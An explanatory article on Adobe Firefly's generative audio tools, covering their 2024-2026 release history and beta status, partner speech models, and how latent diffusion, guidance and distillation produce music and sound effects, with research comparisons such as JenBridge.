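# Adobe Firefly's AI tools for music, speech and sound effects

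## What Adobe released on 20 August 2026

Adobe Firefly is a browser-based studio for making images, video, sound and designs with generative AI. Its owner, Adobe, is the American software company that makes Photoshop and the video editor Premiere. On 20 August 2026, Adobe announced that Firefly's audio tools were "now generally available for all", meaning that they were no longer tests and were open to every customer.

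Each of the three tools has its own Firefly model. Generate Music uses the Firefly Music Model to compose an original track that suits a video's length and mood. Generate Speech turns a written script into a voiceover with the Firefly Speech Model or, if the user prefers, a model from the voice company ElevenLabs. Generate Sound Effects uses the Firefly Audio Model to make sounds that match the action and timing of a clip. It can make effects and ambient noise but not music or speech, according to Adobe's help page *Generate sound effects using text prompts*.

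Users direct the music and sound-effects tools with a prompt, a short text description of what they want. Generate Music can also analyse an uploaded video and suggest a prompt, according to 9to5Mac's *Adobe Firefly’s music, voiceover, and sound effects generation tools now generally available*. Generate Sound Effects also accepts a recording of the user mimicking the sound they want. The music, speech and sound-effects tools all run in Firefly's desktop and mobile web versions.

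Most of Adobe's promises concerned rights. It called the audio "commercially safe", meaning that a business can use it without infringing anyone else's rights, and the music "universally licensed", so that creators need not worry about a platform taking their videos down. It also promised "studio-quality" sound with no separate subscription. In Adobe's post, two working creators, Esther Rehema and Madeline Salazar, described how much trouble the music tool saved them in finding or licensing songs, and Adobe cited a Berklee College of Music survey that it had supported. The Next Web's *Adobe Firefly can now generate music, speech and sound effects* noted that Adobe had supplied both testimonials, and that "commercially safe", the phrase Adobe kept repeating, describes legal exposure, not sound quality.

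In the same post, Adobe announced a free tier of Firefly AI Assistant, a conversational helper still in beta, and the addition of a Google video model. Each audio tool has its own page in Firefly and works without the assistant, but the combined announcement caused some confusion in the coverage. Thurrott's *Adobe Firefly Now Generates Production-Quality Music, Speech, and Sound Effects* presented the audio tools as an update to the assistant.

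### Firefly models and partner models

"Firefly" is the name of both a family of AI models that Adobe builds and the app in which customers use them. Adobe (2024) used the name only for the models, which people then knew almost entirely for pictures. Adobe (2025) described Firefly as an "all-in-one creative AI studio" that offered models from ElevenLabs, Google, Luma AI, OpenAI, Runway and others alongside its own.

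Adobe draws this distinction when challenged. A spokesperson told Creative Bloq, for its article *Adobe claims its AI tools are 'commercially safe'*, that Adobe trains its Firefly models only on content it has the rights to use. Adobe says the app is a separate matter because it also hosts other companies' systems.

Adobe calls those systems partner models. In contract terms that took effect on 8 May 2026, Adobe (2026) defines them as third-party generative models that it integrates into its own products. When a customer picks one, Adobe passes along the text prompt and any reference images or video the customer has uploaded. In its guide to partner models, Adobe promises that nobody will train on that material and says it admits only models whose developer or host agrees to this by contract. Adobe leaves it to the customer to decide whether a partner model is appropriate for the project.

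Of the three audio tools, only Generate Speech lets users choose between Adobe's own model and a partner's. TechRadar's *Adobe Firefly's new AI music tool is way better than I expected* reported two options in its menu on launch day, Adobe's model and ElevenLabs Multilingual v2. To use the ElevenLabs model, a user first clicks through a dialog box about how partner models differ and then selects it from a dropdown, according to Adobe's *Generate speech using partner models*. Adobe's commercial-safety language applies specifically to the Firefly models, as The Next Web pointed out, so two voiceovers made from the same script on the same page can carry different assurances.

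### From research preview to public beta

The earliest public predecessor of these tools is probably Project Music GenAI Control, which Adobe previewed on 28 February 2024. Adobe Research was developing it with colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, and Carnegie Mellon University. A user would type a prompt such as "sad jazz" to generate a piece of music, then edit it in the same window. They could make it follow a reference melody, change its tempo or structure, choose where the intensity rises and falls, lengthen the clip, remix a section, or turn the piece into a seamless loop. Nicholas Bryan, one of the researchers, compared this to Photoshop and described it as "pixel-level control for music".

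The finished product is much simpler. Adobe's *Generate music*, the current tool's help page, describes a prompt built from tags for vibe, style and purpose, plus settings for energy, tempo and duration. The page has no instructions for supplying a melody or remixing a section. It is an inference that the released tool descends from the 2024 project. In its article on the launch of the music and speech tools, Adobe Research (2025) credits its own staff and Adobe's product teams and does not mention Music GenAI Control.

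Generate Sound Effects grew out of Project Super Sonic and took a year to get from experiment to product, according to Adobe Research (2025). Adobe showed the project in October 2024 at the "Sneaks" session of Adobe MAX, its annual conference. Sneaks are works in progress, and Adobe does not guarantee that any of them will be released, according to RedShark News' *Adobe MAX Sneaks 2024*. Adobe's *Project Super Sonic* describes a demonstration in which a user selected an object in a video and described the sound it should make, or used their own voice to set the timing. The released tool kept the voice input, but its help pages do not mention selecting an object in the picture. Instead, the user places a marker on a timeline and types a description.

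Generate Sound Effects became publicly available in mid-2025, but the exact day is unclear. Adobe's July post *Firefly adds new video capabilities, industry leading AI models* introduced it as a beta, but PetaPixel's *You Can Create Video Sound Effects Using Your Voice in Adobe Firefly* (2025) had already described the tool, including its voice prompts, on 27 June. The July release was probably a relaunch of a tool people could already use. A writer at ProVideo Coalition (2025) reported that two new entries, "Text to Sounds (beta)" and "Voice to Sound Effects (beta)", appeared in the Firefly menu on the morning of 17 July, and that both led to a revamped version of a page Firefly had listed before.

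Adobe released the other two tools, Generate Soundtrack, which made instrumental tracks, and Generate Speech, in public beta at Adobe MAX in Los Angeles on 28 October 2025. It also added ElevenLabs Multilingual v2 to Firefly that day. According to The Letter Two's *Adobe Firefly Adds AI-Powered Soundtrack and Speech Generation*, Alexandru Costin, Adobe's vice president of generative AI, had told reporters the week before that the soundtrack model was the first to make instrumentals "you can use anywhere", including in film and television. Adobe made similar claims about licensing in August 2026.

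### How Generate Soundtrack became Generate Music

Adobe renamed Generate Soundtrack to Generate Music between late June and early August 2026. Its help page *Generate soundtrack for an uploaded video*, dated 23 June, uses the old name with a beta label. The page for Generate Music, dated 7 August, has neither the old name nor the beta label.

Generate Music and Generate Soundtrack may be the same tool. The two pages describe the same tags for vibe, style and purpose in the same purple, blue and green, the same energy and tempo settings, and the same batch of four variations. Both also include advice to avoid asking for calm heavy metal. An earlier version of Adobe's product page, *AI music generator*, advertises Generate Soundtrack, and a later version advertises Generate Music in nearly the same words.

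In October 2025 Adobe said that Generate Soundtrack, the beta version of the tool, ran on the Firefly Audio Model. In August 2026 it credited Generate Music to the Firefly Music Model and used the name Firefly Audio Model for the model behind its sound-effects tool. Adobe may have trained a new model for music or given the old one a more specific name. The announcement does not explain the change, so it is unclear whether the finished tool uses the same model as the beta.

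### Which tools were still in beta

Adobe's *Firefly AI Assistant FAQ* defines a beta as a version that does not represent the final product, may contain bugs that cause failures or data loss, and may never lead to a commercial release. Private betas have a waitlist, while public betas are open to customers generally. Generate Soundtrack was in public beta, so customers could try it ten months before its general availability.

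The label can also matter legally. The contract terms of May 2026 give some business customers extra coverage for certain partner models, but exclude any feature that Adobe marks as beta, trial, preview or something similar. Those terms apply to image and video models from Google and OpenAI, so they don't directly cover the audio tools.

Press coverage in August mostly described three tools leaving beta together. TechRadar called them new and said they had been "in beta for sometime". RedShark News' *Adobe Firefly's AI audio tools go live* referred to previews at the previous year's MAX, but customers could use two of the tools from that day on. Adobe's help pages suggest a more staggered release.

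Generate Music fits the August story best, because it had a beta label in late June and none by 7 August. Generate Speech looks similar, although the dates are further apart. Adobe's *Supported languages in Generate Speech* had the label when it first appeared in October 2025, and Adobe's *Generate speech from text* had it that November. The 11 August 2026 version of the languages page does not have it.

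Generate Sound Effects had probably left beta by the end of 2025, with the August announcement making that official and bringing the other two tools up to the same status. Adobe's help page *Generate sound effects using your voice as a guide* already had no beta label on 5 December 2025, more than eight months before the announcement. A missing label is weak evidence of a formal change, and Adobe's documentation is inconsistent. In August the help menu listed both "Generate soundtrack (beta)" and "Generate music", and in mid-September the "What's new" page still had older entries for the soundtrack and speech betas below the August entries for the finished tools. But outdated labels left in place are easier to explain than a label removed early by accident.

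### The audio tools in Firefly since August

Adobe has been building the same functions into other parts of Firefly, most importantly the Firefly video editor, a browser-based timeline for arranging clips, titles and sound. At the October 2025 briefing, Costin said Adobe made the editor because customers were generating clips in Firefly, downloading them and assembling them in Premiere, and it wanted to make that easier. The editor began as a private beta, but by 16 January 2026 a community notice from Rawat (2026), in *Adobe Firefly*, was promoting it simply as a beta, together with speech and soundtrack generation.

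By March, users could generate sound effects without leaving the editor. Adobe's *Generate Sound effects* describes a panel beside the video preview where the user types a description and sets a duration. The user can also record their voice to set the timing while the timeline plays silently. The results go onto the timeline like any other clip. In August, Adobe added voiceover recording straight into the timeline, as an alternative to using a synthetic voice. The editor was still in beta that month, though the sound generator was not.

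Adobe MAX 2026, held in Miami Beach on 10 November, brought little audio news. Adobe's main announcements were a wider role for its Creative Agent (the system behind Firefly AI Assistant), new design, video and image editing features, a tool for building repeatable workflows, and a gallery of ready-made tasks called Quick Actions (Adobe, 2026). The most visible audio news was that Premiere gained audio separation, a feature for working on existing recordings (Levytam, 2026, *Adobe Updates Photoshop, Premiere, and Lightroom With New AI Editing Tools*).

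By 4 December, however, Adobe listed a second ElevenLabs model, Eleven v4, for Generate Speech, alongside the Multilingual v2 model that TechRadar had found on launch day. Firefly users can now also use both models without opening Generate Speech, through the AI Assistant's text-to-speech function or Quick Actions. The same list has no partner models for the music or sound-effects generators.

Project Sound Stager, previewed at Adobe's 2025 Sneaks, may indicate where the company's sound effects tools go next. It was presented by Oriol Nieto, one of the researchers behind Generate Sound Effects. According to Adobe Research, it analyses a video's images, pacing and mood and builds a layered soundscape from them. The tool that became generally available in August 2026 does much less on its own. When TechRadar's reviewer uploaded a 12-second clip, the tool did not choose sounds to match it, and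 the reviewer had to describe what to generate.

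## How a model turns a text prompt into sound

Adobe has published very little about how its three production models work. Its August announcement describes what each one does but not its architecture, size or training method, and posts by Adobe Research also describe only what the models do. Adobe has published summaries of the training content of Firefly Image Model 5 (Adobe, 2025) and Firefly Video Model 2 (Adobe, 2026), as the EU's AI Act requires for general-purpose models, but it appears not to have published one for any of the audio models.

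The best public clues are research papers by people who worked on these tools or their forerunners. *Sketch2Sound* (Flores García, Nieto and colleagues, 2024) describes a text-to-sound model that can also follow a vocal imitation. Justin Salamon and Oriol Nieto, two of the researchers behind Generate Sound Effects, co-wrote it. *Presto! Distilling Steps and Layers for Accelerating Music Generation* (Novack, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), co-written by Nicholas Bryan, one of the creators of Project Music GenAI Control, describes a very fast music generator.

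Both papers use latent diffusion, which starts from random noise and gradually removes it to produce a compressed version of a sound. It is a reasonable guess that Firefly's music and sound-effects models do the same, but Adobe has not confirmed it. The papers are also about two years older than the finished tools, and Novack and colleagues wrote that they did not plan to release their model.

*A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) sorts most current music generators into two groups. One uses latent diffusion. The other converts audio into tokens, which are entries from a fixed vocabulary, and predicts them in order, much as a chatbot's language model predicts words. MusicGen, an open model from 2023, predicts 200 tokens for each second of music. Some newer systems plan a piece with tokens and then render it with diffusion. According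 to the tutorial, neither method was clearly better in the only comparison that held training data and architecture fixed, so listening to Firefly's output would not settle which one Adobe uses. The Firefly Speech Model's method is even harder to guess, because speech synthesis must also pronounce a given script.

### From sound wave to latents

Digital audio is a list of numbers. Each number, called a sample, records the height of the sound wave at one instant. The sample rate is the number of samples per second, often 44,100 (44.1 kHz) for music and 48,000 (48 kHz) for video. Stereo uses two lists, one for each ear.

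Early neural networks for audio generated the many numbers in a digital recording one at a time, which was slow. Jukebox, which made whole songs with singing in 2020, worked on a compressed version of the audio instead, but it still took hours per song and the fidelity was low.

Current systems compress audio much more, using an autoencoder, a network with two halves. The encoder turns a recording into a short sequence of vectors called latents, and the decoder turns the sequence back into a waveform. Researchers train both halves together until the output closely matches the input. Many systems use a variational autoencoder, which penalizes latents that stray far from a standard bell-curve distribution. This keeps the latents in an orderly range, which helps the network that later generates new ones.

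The sound model in *Sketch2Sound* is a convenient example. Its encoder converts 48 kHz mono audio into vectors of 64 numbers each, at 40 vectors per second, so one vector covers 25 milliseconds. For thirty seconds of sound:

- The waveform has 30 × 48,000 = 1,440,000 samples.
- The compressed version has 30 × 40 = 1,200 vectors, or 1,200 × 64 = 76,800 numbers.

That is about 19 times fewer numbers. The sequence is also 1,200 times shorter, which probably matters more because these systems mostly use transformers, networks in which every position in a sequence exchanges information with every other. The computation required for that exchange grows with the square of the sequence's length.

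*Stable Audio 3* (Evans, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent family of music and sound-effects models from the company Stability AI. Their encoder takes 44.1 kHz stereo and produces fewer than 11 vectors per second, with 256 numbers in each. Thirty seconds of audio becomes 323 vectors, compared with 1,200 in the Adobe paper, although each vector is four times as large. The shorter sequences allow the smaller models in the family to run on consumer graphics cards, and the smallest on a laptop.

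Compression loses detail, so the autoencoder limits how good anything made with it can sound. According to Modrzejewski and colleagues, heavy compression usually degrades high frequencies, phase (how waves line up in time) and the stereo image. Evans and colleagues address this by comparing the decoder's output with the original at seven time and frequency resolutions, both for the left and right channels and for their sum and difference. They also train a small diffusion model alongside the autoencoder, so that the latents suit the generator. Presto avoids part of the problem by generating mono audio, which a separate network then converts to stereo.

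### Adding and removing noise

Once the autoencoder is finished, researchers freeze it and train a second network, the generator, to produce new latents. They do this by spoiling real ones. In Stable Audio 3, the recipe takes the latents of a real recording, x₀, and mixes them with random numbers, ε:

xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + tε

When t is 0, the mixture is the clean recording, and when t is 1, it is pure noise. The network receives the mixture, the value of t and a text description of the recording. It predicts v = ε − x₀, the direction from the clean sound to the noise. Training reduces the average squared error of this prediction over many recordings and noise levels.

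With the correct prediction, the original latents can be recovered from the noisy mixture. Suppose one entry in the latents is 0.8 and the noise for that entry is −0.4. At t = 0.25, the mixture is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × (−0.4) = 0.5. The correct prediction is the noise minus the original value, or −0.4 − 0.8 = −1.2. Subtracting t times the prediction from the mixture gives 0.5 − 0.25 × (−1.2) = 0.8.

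To make a new sound, the system starts at t = 1 with only random numbers. The network predicts a direction and the system moves a small step back along it, repeating this until t reaches 0. Each step updates the whole clip at once, whereas a token model would work from beginning to end. Different starting numbers produce different sounds for the same prompt, so the system can easily offer several variations.

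The system goes from noise to sound in small steps because a single step, though possible in principle, would blur the result. Pure noise is compatible with every sound that fits the prompt, and a network trained on squared error predicts the average of them all. For example, the average of many drum hits at slightly different moments is a smear. After a small step, the mixture already resembles some of those sounds more than others, so the next average covers fewer possibilities and is sharper.

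Strictly speaking, the Stable Audio 3 recipe is called flow matching. *Sketch2Sound* and Presto use earlier diffusion recipes, which have a different mixing formula and a network that predicts something other than this direction, such as the clean sound. Modrzejewski and colleagues treat diffusion and flow matching as one family, and Evans and colleagues call their own models latent diffusion.

### Steering by text

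A separate text encoder first turns the prompt into vectors that the generator can use. The generator draws on these vectors at every layer through cross-attention, which lets each moment of the sound take information from the relevant parts of the prompt. Stable Audio 3 uses a ready-made text encoder, T5Gemma, and cuts off any text beyond the first 256 vectors. The generator also receives the requested duration, and Presto accepts a tempo in beats per minute as well.

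A word's effect on the sound depends on the descriptions in the training data. For most of their music, Evans and colleagues assembled these descriptions from catalogue details such as title, genre, mood, instruments and tempo, often shuffling the details or leaving some out. The model works best when a prompt resembles a catalogue entry. They recommend that all users start prompts with "TrackType: Music, VocalType: Instrumental", which improves the results significantly.

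Even so, a generator trained this way tends to follow prompts only loosely. The standard remedy is classifier-free guidance. At each step the network makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one with a blank in its place, and the system exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = D(blank) + w × [D(prompt) − D(blank)]

Here D is the network's prediction and w is the guidance weight. With w = 1, the formula gives the ordinary prediction for the prompt. If the network predicts 0.2 for one number without the prompt and 0.3 with it, a weight of 5 gives 0.2 + 5 × 0.1 = 0.7, well beyond either prediction. One network can make both predictions because researchers randomly blank out the description during training, in 10% of cases for Stable Audio 3.

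Flores García and colleagues found that a weight of 5 for the text worked well, with a separate weight for the vocal imitation. Evans and colleagues used a weight of 7 for their model before they sped it up. Higher weights bring the sound closer to the prompt, but Novack and colleagues note that guidance makes the results less varied. Guidance also normally doubles the number of predictions.

### Why generation now takes seconds

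Once the noise is removed, the decoder turns the latents into a waveform in a single pass. The earlier noise-removal steps take most of the time, because each one runs a large network again. In 2024, Novack and colleagues wrote that generating about 32 seconds of audio usually took at least 5 to 20 seconds.

The main remedy is distillation, in which researchers use a slow "teacher" model to train a "student" that needs fewer steps. Presto's version works roughly like this:

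1. The student receives noisy music and tries to clean it in one jump.
2. The researchers add fresh noise to the student's output and pass it to two other networks. One is the teacher, which models real music. The other trains continually on the student's own output.
3. The difference between the two networks' predictions indicates how the student's music departs from real music, and training nudges the student in the direction that reduces it.
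4. A further network, called a discriminator, trains to tell real music from generated music. The student trains to defeat it, which makes the output more realistic.

Novack and colleagues also reduced the computation in each step by skipping some of the network's layers when the mixture is very noisy and there is little detail to work on. Layer skipping alone made the original model about 27% faster and slightly improved its scores. Combining it with the student was harder, because training became unstable unless they did the layer skipping first and skipped fewer layers.

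The resulting model needed 4 steps, while the original ran its network 80 times. It produced 32 seconds of mono audio in 0.23 seconds, 18 times faster than the original, and the same length of stereo in 0.435 seconds, 10 times faster. Its output was less varied. It scored 0.14 on recall, a measure of how much of the range of real music a model covers, compared with 0.20 for the original.

Stable Audio 3 shows the state of the method in May 2026. Evans and colleagues first train an ordinary model that needs 50 steps to generate audio. This model becomes the teacher for a student model, which learns in a short warm-up to predict the teacher's finished output in one jump from any point in the process. The teacher uses guidance, so the student learns to reproduce its effect without making two predictions per step. The student's one-jump results are blurry because they average over possible outputs,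 so the last stage replaces the teacher with a discriminator, which compares the student's output with real recordings that have the same description.

The finished model can generate sound in a single step, but it does better with eight. At each step it predicts the clean sound, and the system then adds fresh noise, less each time, for the next attempt. Evans and colleagues call this ping-pong sampling. Later steps can correct early mistakes, which would carry forward in ordinary step-by-step generation.

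| Model | Steps | Audio produced | Time | Graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presto, before distillation | 80 | 32 s, mono | about 4.1 s | Nvidia A100 |
| Presto | 4 | 32 s, mono | 0.23 s | Nvidia A100 |
| Stable Audio 3 large, before speed-up | 50 | 2 min, stereo | 3.90 s | Nvidia H200 |
| Stable Audio 3 large | 8 | 2 min, stereo | 0.81 s | Nvidia H200 |
| Stable Audio 3 large | 8 | 6 min 20 s, stereo | 1.80 s | Nvidia H200 |

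The two systems ran on different hardware, so the table does not show which is faster, but both were much faster with fewer steps. Stable Audio 3's eight-step version also scored better than its 50-step version on automatic measures of quality and prompt matching. Using one step cut the time for two minutes of music to 0.28 seconds but made the quality score much worse. On a MacBook Pro with an M4 chip, the smallest model made two minutes of music in 3.1 seconds with Apple's acceleration software and 5.9 seconds on the main processor alone.

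These times cover only the model. A Firefly user also waits for uploads, downloads and perhaps a queue on Adobe's servers, so the tool's speed is poor evidence about the underlying model.

### Clips of different lengths

Diffusion models update a whole clip at once, so the system has to set the length before it starts. Older models always generated the longest clip they supported and filled the unused part with silence. Stable Audio 2.5, the previous version, took 0.85 seconds whether the user wanted 20 seconds of music or 190. When Evans and colleagues made it generate only 20 seconds' worth of latents, the time halved but the quality dropped sharply, because it had never trained on such short sequences.

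Stable Audio 3 reserves only enough vectors for the clip and six seconds of silence at the end, which the system can trim off. A 20-second clip takes 280 vectors, compared with about 4,150 for the maximum of 6 minutes 20 seconds. To allow this, Evans and colleagues trained on clips of many lengths and excluded the padding from both the network's calculations and its error score. They used more noise for longer clips, because neighbouring moments in a recording resemble each other and a long clip stays partly recognisable at a noise level that would hide a short one. They also added random stretches of silence to the ends of training clips, which taught the model to end clips cleanly.

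The model can produce audio of any length up to its maximum, but its large version matches prompts well at two minutes and much less well at the full 6 minutes 20 seconds. From informal listening, Evans and colleagues suspect that the training data is the cause. Most of the very long recordings were ambient or classical music, so asking for a long track pushes the result towards those styles whatever the prompt. Twenty-second clips also scored worse than two-minute ones, perhaps because most of the short training examples were loops and the test compared them with full songs.

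The same network can extend or repair an existing recording. In a tenth of the training examples, Evans and colleagues kept only the opening and had the model continue it. In another tenth, they cut out between one and ten segments for the model to fill. Filling a gap worked better than continuing because the model had music on both sides to match. Adobe's 2024 preview of Music GenAI Control included lengthening a clip and remixing a section, and this kind of training is one way to make both possible.

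### How researchers measure the result

Three kinds of test recur in this research. Fréchet Audio Distance, or FAD, compares a whole set of generated clips with a set of real ones. A fixed, pre-trained network turns each clip into a vector of features. The researchers then work out the average (μ) and the covariance (Σ, which describes how the features vary and vary together) of each set, and calculate:

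FAD = ‖μ_g − μ_r‖² + tr(Σ_g + Σ_r − 2(Σ_g Σ_r)^½)

The letters g and r stand for generated and real, and tr means the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first part measures how far apart the two sets' averages are, and the rest measures how differently the sets are spread out. A lower score is better.

FAD cannot score an individual clip, and a FAD score means little unless the reader knows which network produced the features, which real recordings served as the reference and how many clips were used. Small sets tend to give scores that are too high. The choice of network can also change which model scores better. In *Sketch2Sound*, Flores García and colleagues calculated FAD with two networks for a text-only model and for one that also followed the loudness, brightness and pitch of a voice. The voice-guided model scored slightly better with one network (2.51 against 2.57) and worse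 with the other (0.312 against 0.27).

FAD scores can also conflict with listeners' ratings. In the Stable Audio 3 tests of five-second sound effects, a rival model, Woosh Flow, had a worse FAD than the older Stable Audio Open (0.580 against 0.501), but listeners rated its quality higher on average (3.45 against 2.95). Evans and colleagues attribute this to Woosh Flow's narrower range of frequencies, which worsens its FAD. For music, according to Modrzejewski and colleagues, FAD correlates only weakly with people's preferences.

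The CLAP score measures how well a sound matches its prompt. CLAP is a model trained on recordings and their descriptions to give a recording and a fitting description similar vectors. The score is the cosine similarity between the sound's vector and the prompt's, which measures how closely they point in the same direction. Higher is better, and some papers multiply the score by 100. The score does not measure sound quality, and it can reflect only the distinctions that CLAP learned in training.

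In the Stable Audio 3 music test, four Stability AI models had almost identical CLAP scores, between 0.390 and 0.395, but listeners' average ratings for relevance to the prompt ranged from 3.60 to 4.30. Stable Audio 3's CLAP scores may also be inflated by its training. Evans and colleagues used one CLAP model to train it and a different one to score it, but a system rewarded by one will probably do well on the other.

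Listening tests, in which people rate the clips, are the only one of the three methods that can catch a fault nobody thought to measure. They are also slow and expensive, so the panels are small. Evans and colleagues had 14 participants rate clips for overall quality, relevance to the prompt and, for music, musicality. Individual ratings for the same model often varied by a point or more, so small differences between averages, including some of those in relevance, may be due to chance. Novack and colleagues had 16 people give each clip a single score from 0 to 100 for both quality and fit with the prompt. Presto scored higher than its slower original and Stable Audio Open, by statistically significant margins. But the clips had been cut to ten seconds, which is too short to show whether a piece of music develops or just repeats. Neither panel judged whether a sound suited a video.

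## How Generate Music makes a backing track

Users of Generate Music can start from a video or from text alone, and the main controls are the same either way.

### From upload to download

After an upload, Firefly analyses the video and proposes a prompt, according to Adobe's *Generate music for videos*, the help page for this route. The analysis covers the clip's sound as well as its picture, according to the product page, Adobe's *Free AI music generator*. The prompt is a sentence with some fixed words and three kinds of editable tag:

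- Vibe sets the mood. The ready-made tags include chill, happy, sad, romantic and dark.
- Style sets the genre or the instruments, with tags such as lo-fi, jazz, classical and hip hop.
- Purpose describes what the music is for, such as a workout, studying or a party.

Users can delete tags, pick others from the lists or type their own, for which Adobe recommends descriptive adjectives.

When TechRadar's reviewer uploaded a 27-second clip from a tablet review, Firefly suggested "a calm, thoughtful song with ambient electronic style for a product demonstration". The vibe is "calm" and "thoughtful", the style is "ambient electronic" and the purpose is "product demonstration". After adding "jazz", "cinematic", "vlog" and "trailer" and raising the energy from low to medium, the reviewer liked the second batch of tracks much better.

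Energy and tempo are separate settings with three levels each. They overlap, because energy runs from "soft and calm" to "fast and lively" and tempo runs from slow to fast. Adobe does not explain what happens if a user combines high energy with a slow tempo. Its instructions also do not mention a way to set an exact number of beats per minute, which the research model Presto accepts. An editor who wants to cut a video to the beat therefore has to generate the music first and then find the beat.

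The track's duration matches the video's by default, but the user can change it. An indicator beside the Generate button shows how many credits the job will use. Firefly generates four variations, and the user can play each one with the video before choosing.

Users who start from a video can get either a copy of it with the chosen track added, in the original format (MOV or MP4), or the track alone as a WAV file, which any editing program can open. The separate file is more useful to anyone who still has to balance the music against a voiceover. Users who start from text get the WAV file.

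### Limits on length, language and content

The finished tool is still only for instrumentals. Adobe describes it as a source of background music and rules out vocals and songwriting.

Tracks can last from five seconds to five minutes. The beta's maximum length is unclear. The Letter Two gave it as 60 seconds in October 2025, but The Verge's launch report, *Adobe’s new AI audio tools can add soundtracks and voice-overs to videos*, gave five minutes.

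Users must write prompts in English. On a mobile device, an uploaded video must be a MOV or MP4 file under 100 MB and no longer than five minutes. The size limit will often matter more than the time limit, because a five-minute file under 100 MB can average only about 2.7 megabits per second, which is low for high-definition phone footage. Adobe lists no equivalent limits for desktop users.

Contradictory tags, such as calm with heavy metal, give unpredictable results, and Adobe warns that the music will often favour one and neglect the other. *Video-Guided Text-to-Music Generation Using Public Domain Movie Collections* (Kim, Novack and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem with MusicGen, the open token-based model. Given the prompt "a film soundtrack for a peaceful scene in a thriller movie", two sizes of the model both overemphasised "thriller" and produced music that did not suit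 a peaceful scene, so the researchers stopped putting film genres in their prompts.

This is probably because few training recordings have both descriptions, so a model has little to learn the combination from. Unusual mixtures don't always cause problems, though. The TechRadar reviewer's second prompt combined ambient electronic music with jazz. Adobe advises adjusting the vibe first and then choosing a style that goes with it.

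### Whether the music follows the picture

Accounts of the October 2025 launch differed on how closely the music fits the footage. Engadget's *Adobe's Firefly can now use AI to generate soundtracks, speech and video* reported that the tool "syncs and times it precisely with that footage", and Adobe Research wrote that the clips "automatically synchronize with the video". But The Letter Two reported that Firefly did not match a track to the right scene and that creators had to line up the music with the action themselves.

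These accounts are compatible if "synchronize" was used loosely, to mean only that the soundtrack starts and stops with the video. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Adobe’s new Firefly can create ‘custom, fully-licensed’ AI soundtracks for video*, Adobe said it would automatically trim the soundtrack to the length of the video.

Adobe's more recent descriptions support this reading. In August 2026, Adobe promised music "tuned to your video's length and mood" but claimed to match "action, timing and energy" only for sound effects. In its list of new features, updated in November, Adobe says the music matches the "vibe and style" of a video. The help pages do not describe a way to mark a cut or ask for a change at a particular second.

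Generate Music therefore matches a video's mood and length, but there is no good evidence that it matches cuts or actions. In the documented process, the video affects the music only through the suggested prompt and the default duration. The prompt for the tablet clip contained no times, so a drum hit could have landed on a cut only by chance. The music model may also use the images directly, but it wouldn't need to in order to do what Adobe now promises.

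To make the music change with the scene, a user can generate a track for each scene and join the tracks in an editor. Researchers have been trying to automate both steps.

### How research systems use the video itself

Turning a video into a text prompt loses most of what is in it. The alternative is to give the music model information from the images directly. Kim and colleagues did this by adding a small video component, called an adapter, to MusicGen. A ready-made video network first converts the clip into numbers that describe what it contains. The music model already used cross-attention to draw on the text prompt, and the adapter adds a second source:

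output = attention to text + α × attention to video

The number α sets how much weight the video gets, and the system learns it in training. The researchers left the original model unchanged and trained only the new parts, so they needed far less data than they would have to train a new model. They used 736 clips from 299 public-domain films, about 36.5 hours, paired with clean copies of the soundtracks. For the medium-sized MusicGen, the adapter improved automatic scores and listeners' ratings of how well the music fitted the film's mood and genre. But the system made only 30 seconds of music at a time, and those ratings did not cover timing.

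Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *JenBridge*, tackled longer videos with several scenes. Their system, from the company Jen Music AI, works in five steps:

1. Scene-detection software splits the video wherever the picture changes sharply, with a minimum of eight seconds per scene.
2. One AI model writes a caption for each scene, and a second turns the caption into a music prompt. In one training example, a runner warming up by a river at dawn became rock and pop at 120 beats per minute, with a relaxing and happy mood.
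3. An image network converts every frame of the scene into a vector, and the system averages them.
4. A flow-matching model generates music for the scene from the prompt and the averaged vector.
5. A language model reads the captions and prompts for each pair of neighbouring scenes and chooses how to join their music.

The average in the third step is F = (1/T) Σ E(fₜ), where E(fₜ) is the vector for frame t and T is the number of frames. It captures what a scene looks like but not the order of events, because reversing the frames would give the same average. JenBridge can therefore change the music when the scene changes, but it cannot time a drum hit to a punch within a scene.

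The language model can join two pieces of music with an abrupt cut, a silent gap, a fade out and in, or a newly generated bridge. In the examples in its instructions, a misty lake followed by a car chase calls for an abrupt cut, and a flower opening followed by a sweep over a forest calls for a bridge.

To make a bridge, JenBridge uses a model trained to fill gaps in music and guides it with a blend of the two scenes. The blending formula, spherical interpolation, is

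slerp(a, b, τ) = [sin((1 − τ)θ) a + sin(τθ) b] / sin θ

where a and b are the vectors for the two scenes, θ is the angle between them, and τ is how far the blend has moved from a to b. An ordinary average would shrink the result. For two vectors of length 1 at right angles, the ordinary midpoint has a length of about 0.71, but the spherical midpoint still has a length of 1. JenBridge uses the midpoint for the text prompts and a gradual blend for the latents.

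Yu and colleagues tested the system on 120 film trailers of about 90 seconds each, with an average of 4.7 scenes. Ten people rated the soundtracks from 1 to 5. The researchers also measured the similarity between each scene's vector and its music's vector, much as a CLAP score does for text and sound. Of the other models they compared, VidMuse, an open video-to-music model, performed best.

| System | Similarity of picture and music | Rating for transitions |
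|---|---|---|
| JenBridge | 0.224 | 4.2 |
| JenBridge, always using a generated bridge | 0.221 | 3.5 |
| JenBridge, always using an abrupt cut | 0.195 | 2.8 |
| JenBridge, without the image vectors | 0.171 | 3.1 |
| VidMuse, whole video at once | 0.148 | 2.5 |
| VidMuse, scene by scene | 0.162 | 1.8 |

JenBridge scored 1.7 points higher than VidMuse for transitions. The paper's text gives the difference as 0.9, but that is the difference in overall rating (4.3 against 3.4). Choosing among the four kinds of transition worked better than always using the most elaborate one. That choice explains only part of JenBridge's lead, since it also beat the scene-by-scene version of VidMuse by 2.8 to 1.8 when both used only abrupt cuts.

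These results come from a small panel and a benchmark the developers built, and the comparison left out commercial products such as Firefly. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that the language model processes only two scenes at a time, so it cannot plan a musical arc for the whole film. They add that the system ignores speech and other sound in the video, which can lead to poor choices when the dialogue sets the mood.

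Training on video also made the music sound noticeably worse. Yu and colleagues trained the basic music model on 3,700 hours of licensed, high-quality songs, but the 600 hours of paired video and music came from a public dataset with lower audio quality. This may be one reason for a company like Adobe to turn the video into text first. A text-to-music model needs only licensed music with descriptions, which is easier to get than licensed music matched to video.

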